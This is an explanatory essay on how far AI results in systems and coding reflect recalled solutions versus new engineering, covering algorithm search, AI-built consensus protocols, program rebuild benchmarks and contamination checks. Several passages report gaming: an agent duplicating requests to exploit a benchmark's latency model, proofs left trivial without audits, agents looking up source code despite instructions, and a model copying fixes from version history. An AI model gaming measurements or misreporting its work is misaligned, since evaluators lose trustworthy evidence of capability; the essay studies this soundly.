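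One of the problems resembles the worked example. Cloud companies sell spot instances, spare machines that cost 60–90% less than regular ones but that the company can take back at any time. The job has a deadline, and every move to a new machine takes set-up time. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job with a steady schedule and takes any spot machine available once the job falls behind. When machines come and go quickly, the job keeps having to set up again and gets little done. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable spot machines have been lately and, if there is time to spare, waits instead of taking one that will probably disappear. It met every deadline and saved 7% more money than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads.

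The models may well have read about Uniform Progress, which dates from 2024, but that wouldn't have given them the improvement. Cheng and colleagues then let jobs move between regions. Nobody had published a policy for this version of the problem, so the models are less likely to have recalled a complete solution. OpenEvolve's solution cost 26% less than the team's own extension of Uniform Progress, but this is weaker evidence of quality because the extension just tried the other regions in turn and no expert had spent years refining it.

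The load-balancing problem came from AI models made up of many "experts", parts that each process some of the text. The system has to spread the busy experts over many GPUs. DeepSeek's open-source program placed the busiest experts first and took about 540 milliseconds. An unpublished version from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds by dealing out the experts in order of load, across the GPUs and back again in a zigzag. OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's program, arrived at the zigzag and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds while balancing the load equally well. This is about five times as fast as the laboratory's version, though the paper's summary table lists the speed-up as twofold.

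Cheng and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the models had trained on the laboratory's code. But the zigzag could easily have appeared elsewhere in their training data, since sports leagues use it to pick even teams. It also improved speed but not the quality of the plan. On the five jobs above, the zigzag gives 3, 2, 2 and 3, 2, the same assignment as longest job first.

The clearest contrast between recalling a solution and finding a new one came from databases, which have to order transactions that use the same data. In the original problem, the scheduler must decide quickly, without knowing in advance what each transaction will read or write. OpenEvolve started with a random order and arrived at the best published algorithm. The team thinks this probably happened because a model had trained on the paper. They then removed those restrictions, leaving a problem with no published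 solution that they knew of. For that problem, OpenEvolve found a new algorithm whose schedules took 34% less time than the published algorithm's (the summary table lists 20%).

Some of that gain came from the easier conditions, because the published algorithm was designed to work quickly with little information. The new algorithm consists of standard techniques, such as trying a transaction in every position and swapping pairs. But the recalled algorithm was no longer the best answer, and the search found a better one.

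In other attempts, OpenEvolve only matched the published cost on a data-transfer problem and did worse than the existing method at compressing an AI model. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the approach suits small, separate pieces of code that a computer can score quickly. They thought it was poorly suited to consensus protocols, whose logic is spread across many machines.

### What happens when machines fail

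A scheduler can work in a demonstration and still lose jobs the first time a machine fails at a bad moment. In kellabyte's *Building A Distributed SQL Database in 30 Days with AI*, "feature complete" work repeatedly turned out to be closer to a prototype.

Engineers look for such faults by fault injection, which means killing machines and dropping, delaying or duplicating messages while the system runs, then checking its results. Human-written systems often fail these tests. *Modeling the Raft Distributed Consensus Protocol in LNT* (2020) reports that the testing tool Jepsen had examined more than twenty distributed systems and found issues in almost all of them. The AI agents in *Agora* (2026) found 15 previously unknown protocol-level bugs in existing consensus software. One bug in an AI's scheduler would therefore be weak evidence that the AI was worse than an engineer.

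*Testing LLM-Generated Distributed Protocol Code* (Das and Coyne, 2026) injected network faults into AI-written versions of three well-known protocols, including Raft. The models did well on the simpler protocols but struggled with complex consensus. Since Raft is thoroughly documented, this suggests recalling a design is not enough to produce code that survives faults. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* makes a similar point about human programmers: "Specifications are not code", even for a protocol like Raft that has a machine-checked proof.

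Another experiment compared a known protocol with a variant that had no known solution. Suppose three machines must agree on 0 or 1, and one crashes while announcing its choice, so that only one of the others hears it. In the published FloodSet protocol, every machine repeats everything it has heard for one more round than the maximum number of crashes. At least one round must then be free of crashes, and after it all the survivors have the same information, so they can all choose the smallest value. Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*, found that GPT and Gemini both retrieved FloodSet. On the variant, in which the machines must all commit to an operation or all abandon it, the models often failed on the first attempt. The researchers' own search program, which used no language model, found a correct protocol. The models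 tested date from around the start of 2026, and a first attempt gave them no chance to learn from their mistakes.

Testing can't cover every case, because ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders even if nothing crashes. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, therefore had agents write both a program and a machine-checked proof that it met its specification. Of seven specifications for distributed data stores, Codex and Claude Code each managed two. The researchers' own system, which builds the program and the proof together in small steps, managed all seven, in an average of 6.9 hours and for $106 each. However, these stores did not have to elect leaders or recover from crashes.

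By October 2026, an AI had designed a consensus protocol that did both. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) first gave Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, the code of an existing protocol, SwiftPaxos, and 20 rounds to find a faster one. Most of its early gains came from well-known optimisations, and its best version averaged 180 milliseconds per request, compared with 196 for SwiftPaxos. The versions from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving requests even though a majority of the machines had survived, which a consensus protocol is supposed to prevent.

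The team then built a specialised harness with notes on 22 papers, reusable code and tools for writing proofs. In about 24 hours, and for about $199, the same model produced a new protocol, A-greement. Its average response time was 12.2% lower than the fastest existing protocol's when half the requests were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were. In each of nine crash tests, the team killed two of five machines, one after the other, and the service returned to at least 90% of its normal speed within about three seconds.

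This was not a controlled comparison, since the first agent had no code for two of the protocols A-greement builds on. Most of A-greement's mechanisms came from published work, and it inherited a flaw from one of its sources, which the researchers removed. But A-greement is more than a recalled design, because it treats frequently and rarely used data differently, and its mechanisms had to work together without ever returning an out-of-date value. The harness also found four previously unreported vulnerabilities in existing protocols, so it could not have copied them from the protocols' papers.

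Whoever owns a scheduler also has to repair it. *DDBench* (2026) attributes the hardest bugs in distributed systems to partial failures and the timing of events on different machines, rather than to faulty logic on one machine. In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 such systems and found substantial gaps in their debugging, including a recurring "tunnel vision".

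### Who supplied the score?

A sceptic can accept these results and still argue that people did the important thinking. With AlphaEvolve, people chose the goal, built the simulator and supplied a program that already worked. The system then tried variations until the score went up. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to provide functionally correct code and their own measures of success.

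Engineers also tune against measurements. They change a setting, run last month's jobs through a simulator and keep the change if the jobs finish sooner, and nobody concludes that they aren't reasoning. Automatic search alone doesn't explain the results either. Hui and colleagues calculate that even a tiny protocol, with 54 possible inputs and two choices for each, allows 2^54 designs, or about 18 quadrillion. OpenEvolve reached its best spot-instance policy on its 389th attempt. The models' proposals must have been far better than random changes, though we can't tell from a high score whether a good proposal came from a remembered trick or from an analysis of the problem.

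The sceptic is right that this is only part of an engineer's work. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students, who reported spending just over 40% of their time on a systems research project designing and evaluating algorithms. Much of the rest went into choosing the problem and building the means to test solutions, which people still did in the Berkeley experiments. Scoring the solutions also required judgment. For the load balancer, the team struggled to decide how to weigh the evenness of the load against the speed of the algorithm, and gave them equal weight.

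Engineers are also expected to notice when a measurement is misleading. Burgelin and colleagues' benchmark gave every message its own random delay, so the agent sent some requests twice over separate connections and used whichever copy arrived first. This lowered the measured response time but would have helped little on a real network, where messages sent together to the same place rarely overtake each other. The researchers noticed this and removed the trick. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem with proofs. Only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof without an automatic audit, compared with 20 when the audit was used. Without it, other runs left gaps or proved something trivial.

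People exploit bad targets too, so these tricks don't prove that the models can't reason. Finding the weakness in the benchmark may have taken some ingenuity. But an agent would have given better evidence of an engineer's judgment by rejecting the duplicate requests itself, because they would not help on a real network, than by reducing the response time by a few more milliseconds.

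## What have AI rebuilds of existing software shown?

The largest known problems that researchers have set for AI are rebuilds, in which agents write a complete new version of an existing program, or of a familiar kind of program such as a compiler. To succeed, an agent has to know a workable design and implement it consistently across thousands of lines of code. An agent can recall much of the design, but recall is a less convincing explanation for a long program that works, because one misremembered detail can break it. A rebuild hardly tests whether an agent can decide what to build, since the original developers have already decided that.

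### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. An agent can run the original program on any input and see its output, but it can't inspect the program file, read the source code or use the internet. It also gets the documentation, some example tests and a tool it can use at any time to score its code on those tests.

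An agent solves a task only if its program prints exactly what the original prints, including error messages, on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. Otherwise, as Epoch AI points out, an agent could store the expected output for each test in a lookup table, which would be a small version of Block's machine. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting code that calls it. When the designers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

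The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilds passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for date annotations, so they don't count as solutions under the strict rule.

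Clark (2026) quotes fuller results in *Import AI 466*. The best run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs and scored above 99% for another four. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, whose original has 61,000 lines of code. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

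Those figures use the best run by any model. Individual models did less well. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also says no model solved any of the largest tasks, although the benchmark's paper counts pkl as a success. Both could be right if the rebuilt pkl, like gotree, passed just under 100% of its tests. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

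The scores date from June 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Epoch AI has also made its public leaderboard harder by dropping the small programs. Each model now attempts the 15 larger ones in two programming languages, three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Scores from the new leaderboard therefore can't be compared with the 56%.

### Did the models remember the source code?

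MirrorCode's targets are mostly open-source programs, so the models' training data probably included the source code that the test withholds. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild programs that did. Epoch AI concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it could not rule out some contribution. It expects the same abilities to carry over to code that a model has never seen.

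The successes are better evidence for this than the failures. A famous program is likely to appear often in the training data, but it may also be unusually large and complicated, so a model could remember parts of it and still fail to rebuild it. A screen for memorised source code can also miss memorised logic, which a model may reproduce in code that looks quite different.

The choice of programming language makes it slightly less likely that the models are just copying remembered code. The original gotree is written in Go, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt it in several languages, at costs of $100–400. The new leaderboard generally uses Go and Ada, and Ada has far less published code to learn from. A model that remembered the Go version well could still translate it into Ada while writing, which would take more than copying, but the design would come from memory.

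Clark sees the benchmark as evidence that an agent can learn how an "alien software program" works purely from its inputs and outputs, which could let AI systems recreate tools they can use but can't inspect. But a program is less alien if its source code was in the training data, so the rebuilds that passed the screen are the ones that support Clark's reading.

The gotree result is much stronger evidence that a model can implement a design in full. Even if the agent remembered gotree's general structure, it still had to make dozens of commands match the original, down to the wording of error messages, and find its own mistakes when they didn't. It worked for 14 hours without human help. In one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, and the run cost $2,600.

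### The same kind of task without visible tests

A month before those scores appeared, a similar benchmark had produced a very different result. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. No model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, but passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

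| | MirrorCode (June 2026) | ProgramBench (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent run the original? | Yes | Yes |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds, on average | None |
| Limits on each attempt | 1 billion tokens on most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Size explains some of the difference, since ProgramBench's largest target has 2.7 million lines of code. But its median program has only about 8,600, roughly half as many as gotree. The requirement to pass every test also matters, although MirrorCode has it too. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, so if the tests were independent, a program that got 99.9% of cases right would pass them all only about 46% of the time.

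The limits on time and steps seem to matter less than one might expect, because in 98.1% of runs the agent submitted its program before reaching them. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per task, compared with $251 on gotree. Without test results to show what was still wrong, the agents stopped far too early. They had the original program to compare with, so they could have written their own tests, as an experienced engineer would have done. Their failure to check their work thoroughly is a real weakness, at least in the models of that spring.

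Some of the tests may also have been unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post about the benchmark, identifies two commands in a biology program that the tests use but the agent's documentation does not mention. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 tasks and reported no such cases. If the post is right, one hidden command could prevent a perfect score, but it would not explain why the best model so rarely reached 95%. A commenter on the post reasonably asked how people would do on the same tasks, since a score of zero means less if skilled engineers would also score zero.

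To test whether the models were recalling the original code, Yang and colleagues made them use a different language. Scores fell for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, as one would expect if they had relied on remembered code. But the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. The rule pushed models towards Python, which some of them may write better, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of recall from that of skill in a particular language.

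In another trial, four models had internet access but were told not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain, but they show why both benchmarks normally block internet access.

### A team of agents writes a C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an attempt to have AI agents write a C compiler, which translates programs written in the C language into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents produced 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for two weeks, according to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C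 compiler*.

Their compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It also compiled the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, according to *Link* (2026), a summary of the project. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* adds that it passed a large part of the "torture test" suite for GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. The suite consists of awkward cases that tend to break compilers.

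The compiler had limitations that Carlini was unable to fix. For example, it couldn't produce the 16-bit x86 code that Linux needs for the first steps of starting up on an ordinary PC, so another compiler had to produce that code.

Sceptics have a good argument that the compiler's division into stages, and the standard methods used for each stage, are almost no evidence of original design. Students have been writing small C compilers in university courses for decades, and the source code of GCC and its main rival, Clang, is public. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look things up, but Opus 4.6 had already learned about compilers in training.

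The reply is that knowing how compilers work is far from enough to build one that can compile Linux. The kernel has millions of lines written by thousands of people, and mistranslating a single line can make the compiled system crash. The 2,000 sessions average about 125 per agent, so each agent also had to keep picking up work that earlier sessions had left unfinished while 15 others were changing the same code.

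Anthropic's earlier models support this reply. According to a passage quoted in *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026), the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, and Opus 4.6 went further. These models presumably learned from much the same textbooks and open-source compilers, so if knowing the material had been enough, the earlier ones should have done as well. More practice on programming tasks may explain the improvement, but such practice would have improved the ability to carry out a long project, which is the ability in dispute.

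Chris Lattner, who created Clang, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship (looking after software as it changes) more important. That is a plausible reading of the experiment, since people had settled the hardest design questions before the agents began.

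### What people and tests supplied

Most of the human contribution came before the agents started, in choosing the goal and building the harness that let 16 agents work on shared code, with tests and feedback to keep them on course. Carlini did not help them write code while they were working. Good tests seem to have been essential. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* says the approach works only when the automatic checks are nearly perfect.

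The 16 agents worked with nobody reading the code, so if a test wrongly accepted a faulty piece of the compiler, other agents would build on it, and if a test wrongly rejected a correct piece, an agent might spend hours breaking something that worked. A person supervising the project would notice many of these mistakes, but here only automatic checks could catch them.

A large test suite is also a detailed specification. A program's documentation might say that the program rejects invalid dates, while a test shows that it rejects 30 February, prints a particular message and continues to the next line. Someone had to decide on each of those behaviours. An AI agent rebuilding the program receives thousands of these decisions already made, and in MirrorCode it can discover more by running the original program on new inputs.

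Nobody has such a specification for software that doesn't exist yet. A company could ask an agent to rebuild its current scheduler and check the result by replaying last month's jobs through both versions. If the company wanted a new scheduler that treated urgent jobs differently, last month's decisions would no longer be the right answers. Before anyone could write the tests, someone would have to decide which jobs count as urgent and how long the others can wait, and making those decisions is much of the engineering.

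Rebuilding software is still real engineering work, because companies pay engineers to replace old systems without changing what those systems do. Lattner thinks manual rewrites and translation are becoming tasks for AI. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures how well models reimplement working programs in another language. In late October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, averaging about $76 and 3 hours 20 minutes per test.

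### Code that someone has to maintain

A rebuild can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the typical program had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the original. Some of the missing code was probably for features that didn't work in the rebuilds. But the models also wrote fewer and longer functions, and often put nearly everything in one file. These differences are mild evidence against word-for-word recall, since a copied program would probably have kept more of its original structure. They also suggest that the models did little to make the programs easy to change. The tests didn't reward maintainability, and even a program that ran far more slowly than the original could have passed.

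Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closer to testing that kind of judgment. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark to ask for changes to existing software and grade them by whether the project's maintainers could accept them. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, even though both are newer than the models that did well at rebuilding gotree. Cognition says models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. An agent rebuilding gotree could settle most questions about what users wanted by running the original program.

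## How do evaluators detect that an answer was recalled?

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation before trusting the results. Evaluators have several ways of doing this and have tried most of them on SWE-bench Verified, which for a year and a half was the standard test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. It has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The original fixes are on the public web, so most models could have been trained on them.

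### Searching the training data

An evaluator with access to the training data can split a test item into short overlapping runs of words and search the data for each. If enough of them turn up, the data probably contains the item. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan looked for such similarities between training data and two sets of short programming exercises. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most like the training data and those least like it. Recall probably explains part of that gap, but exercises with many near-copies online also tend to be the easy, standard ones.

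AI companies seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders have to use public collections as a guide. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. For more than half of the tasks, the fix was still present in the project's code. A search for matching text can miss an answer that someone has reworded or translated into another programming language.

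### Planting marker strings

Benchmark makers can put a canary string, a long random marker, in every file they publish so that AI companies can discard any document that contains it. If a model can recite the marker, it has almost certainly trained on text containing it, because a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) that parts of BIG-bench, which carries such a marker, had entered the training data by mistake, so it left the benchmark out of its results.

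A marker protects only the copies that include it, so if someone pastes a question into a forum without the marker, the filter will let it through. A model that fails to recite the marker may still have trained on the file without memorising that line. Markers couldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes were already in the projects' code.

### Completing the item word for word

Evaluators can also give a model the start of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave eight models the lines of code just before each fix in SWE-bench Verified, without the bug report. At least one section of the model's continuation matched the human fix exactly in 11.7% of tasks for OpenAI's o3-mini, the lowest rate, and 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, the highest.

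Some of these matches could be good guesses, since a fix may be only a line or two long and the code above it may suggest what comes next. The rate rose from 12.1% to 31.6% over successive Claude models. Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to memorisation, but models that are better at programming would also guess correctly more often.

BenchChecker uses passages that are hard to guess: code that recurs within a project, hardly appears elsewhere and doesn't follow from the preceding lines. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would complete 10% of these passages correctly. The probability that it would get at least 6 out of 20 is

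Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(20−*i*), for *i* from 6 to 20, or about 0.011.

Six correct completions would therefore be good evidence that the project was in the training data. BenchChecker then checks the project's public history to see whether the fix was still there at the model's training cutoff. If later edits make this hard to tell, it puts the later code into the buggy version and runs the tests. Wu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with known training data. Given one contaminated task and one clean task, it would rank the contaminated one as more suspicious about 90% of the time.

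### Withholding what the model needs

A model that answers correctly without the information needed to work out the answer may have remembered it. Liang and colleagues gave ten models a project's name and a bug report, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from other popular Python projects, reported accuracy was at most 53%.

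A bug report sometimes contains clues to which file is faulty. One report in the benchmark concerns `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV`, so a programmer who had never seen the project might guess that the faulty file is in a folder called linear_model and has "ridge" in its name. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested a method that compares bug reports only with file paths. The method ranked a correct file first 35.8% of the time in projects whose paths share more words with the reports, and 21.4% of the time in the rest. The difference between 76% and 53% could therefore come partly from how projects name their files.

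Liang and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain this way. They deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in a model's answer also appeared in the human fix. On tasks that came from the same projects but were mostly newer than the benchmark, the highest figure was 18.2%.

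In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each bug report to a model a piece at a time. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained details that were not yet in the prompt. For every model they tested, more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and in more than 18% of tasks the model could recall part of the actual fix or its tests. The 18% figure is more convincing because the 65% figure includes cases where the model named only a file or function, which it might have inferred.

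### Security puzzles without the files

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested recall on public security puzzles, whose solutions are often online. The solver normally has to analyse a compiled program to find a secret string, called the flag. For the recall test, the researchers gave models only the puzzle's description and asked for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF puzzles and at least four consecutive characters of it for 25.9%. GPT-5 and a Codex model produced no complete flags, but produced partial ones for 25.9% and 18.5% of the puzzles, respectively. On the harder NYU-CTF set, no model produced a complete flag, and each produced partial flags for at most 3.3% of the puzzles.

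The percentages imply there were 27 picoCTF puzzles, so Opus 4.7 recited two complete flags, which it is very unlikely to have guessed. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often contain readable words about the puzzle, and four matching characters could be a lucky guess.

With the files, Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27, so reciting flags can account for only a small part of its success. But this test wouldn't detect whether it had reproduced the method from a published walkthrough without being able to reproduce the flag.

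Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed the puzzles or reworded their descriptions. This lowered the solve rate by at most 5 points on picoCTF but by 7.7 to 30 points on NYU-CTF, even though the models had shown almost no recall on NYU-CTF. Chance may explain some of the drop, because the researchers reran only puzzles that a model had already solved, with one attempt at each. An agent that solves a hard puzzle half the time would fail about half of those reruns even if the puzzle were unchanged.

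### Comparing scores across the training cutoff

An answer first published after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, so a drop in scores at that date suggests that recall had been helping. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Code Snippets* on questions from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. They matched 1,318 questions to 134 open-source Java projects and gave 482 of the questions to two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The same two models scored the answers from 1 to 10 against the answers the original askers had accepted. On a sample of 30, the models' scores agreed closely with those of two engineers.

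| | Questions before the cutoff | Questions after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.59 | 5.44 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 5.97 |

Both drops were statistically significant. Alebachew and colleagues also give five examples in which the model repeated the accepted answer almost word for word. On a question about the database library Ebean, it repeated the advice to replace Java's basic type `int` with the object type `Integer`, which many Java programmers would also suggest. On a question about the data tool Debezium, it reproduced the exact expression for reading a database field, which is better evidence of recall.

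The drop may also mean that the later questions were harder. The gap grew slightly when Claude could retrieve the projects' code, with scores of 7.00 on the earlier questions and 5.68 on the later ones. Access to the code might have narrowed the gap if the only problem with the later questions had been the lack of a remembered answer. Programmers were also taking more of their questions to chatbots by the time the later questions were posted, and the questions left on Stack Overflow may have been the ones that chatbots couldn't answer.

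Testing a newer model that had trained on all the questions could help show why the older models' scores dropped. If its scores fell at the same date, the later questions were probably harder. If they didn't, the older models had more likely recalled answers to the earlier questions.

Alebachew and colleagues also told the models to ignore what they knew and rely on the retrieved code. The models then scored lower than they did using only their own knowledge, which the researchers took as a sign of memorised answers. I find this less persuasive than the comparison by date, because a Java programmer who had to ignore everything they knew about Java would do worse too.

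### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that others do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

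Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). For example, the tests for one task reject any solution that doesn't define a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A model that could fix every bug but couldn't guess such details might therefore score only about 84%. Near that level, remembering the original fix could raise a score more than better engineering would. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

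OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the human fix, and a separate check on the strongest cases looked for signs that it had revealed too much to the other models. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given a task's ID, supplied much of its description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This shows that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

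### Have the replacements held up?

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score above 70% doesn't prove that a model recalled answers to broken tasks, because some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

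Agents can also find the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined records of agents working on SWE-Bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

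A model that copies an answer might have been able to produce it anyway. If Opus 4.8 Max had been unable to solve any of the tasks for which it retrieved the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32% when it could no longer look up fixes. It scored 73%, so it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some from training.

Newer benchmarks are designed to use tasks whose solutions were never public. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects, and keeps 76 of the requests private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The projects are public, so a model may have been trained on their code, but it shouldn't have a ready-made solution to recall. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further by using private code licensed from companies. The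 top model on Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%, compared with 46.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE. That difference is weak evidence about recall, because the tasks are different and Real-SWE has only ten.

These benchmarks are better protected than SWE-bench Verified was, but private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. Ganhotra makes this complaint about Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark. The company reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it but didn't say what the tasks were or how they were vetted. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that includes the results of leakage checks.

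### When the model has seen only a paraphrase or a procedure

A model may have trained only on a blog post that explains the fix or on a rewritten version of the code, which makes matching text unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on fixes that developers had since moderately rewritten. Comparing the text caught 77% of them, and running the tests caught another 11%. The remaining 12% were hard to detect even with the projects' full history to search. The researchers had no comparable record of articles and discussions that might have described the fixes.

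GPT-5.2's success on one SWE-bench Verified task shows how hard these cases are to classify. The hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, a popular tool for building websites, and OpenAI traces this knowledge to the release notes. An employer would value an engineer who knew the release notes that well, but on this task the knowledge gave the model a requirement it could not have worked out from the bug report.

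Researchers can sometimes trace an answer to the training documents that contributed to it. They estimate how the probability of the answer would have changed if one document had counted slightly more in training. For an answer *a* and a document *d*, the change is roughly proportional to

∇log *p*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*d*).

The two gradients (∇) give the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters to make the answer and the document, respectively, more probable. *H* describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. The result is large and positive when training on the document also makes the answer much more likely.

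Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two models from the company Cohere, using a sample of five million training documents. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but almost never the answers to simple mathematics questions. In mathematics, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often demonstrated the solution method in a formula or in code.

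This suggests that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers, which involves less copying than reciting an answer does. The evidence comes from older models and simple mathematics, so it doesn't show how current agents write software. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude or GPT because it requires the model's parameters and training data. Even if they had both and found that a document explaining consensus protocols had influenced a model's design, they couldn't tell from that whether the model had copied the design or understood why it works.

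### Seeing an answer is not the same as recalling it

Models often fail on tasks whose answers they have probably seen. Wu and colleagues examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes BenchChecker had flagged as present in the training data, but which the ten best agents in their study consistently failed. In 16 of them, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place, so having trained on the fix didn't help them. One fix was a one-line change to a function that handles time zones, but the model changed a different function.

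A model may also succeed on a contaminated task without needing to recall the answer. To estimate how often recall matters, Wu and colleagues compared scores before and after removing the tasks they had flagged. The solve rate fell by a relative 42.5% for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for models from 2025. The best agent had solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks, and it solved 74.7% of the 174 that remained. If the method flagged the right tasks, that agent would probably have done nearly as well without having seen the answers.

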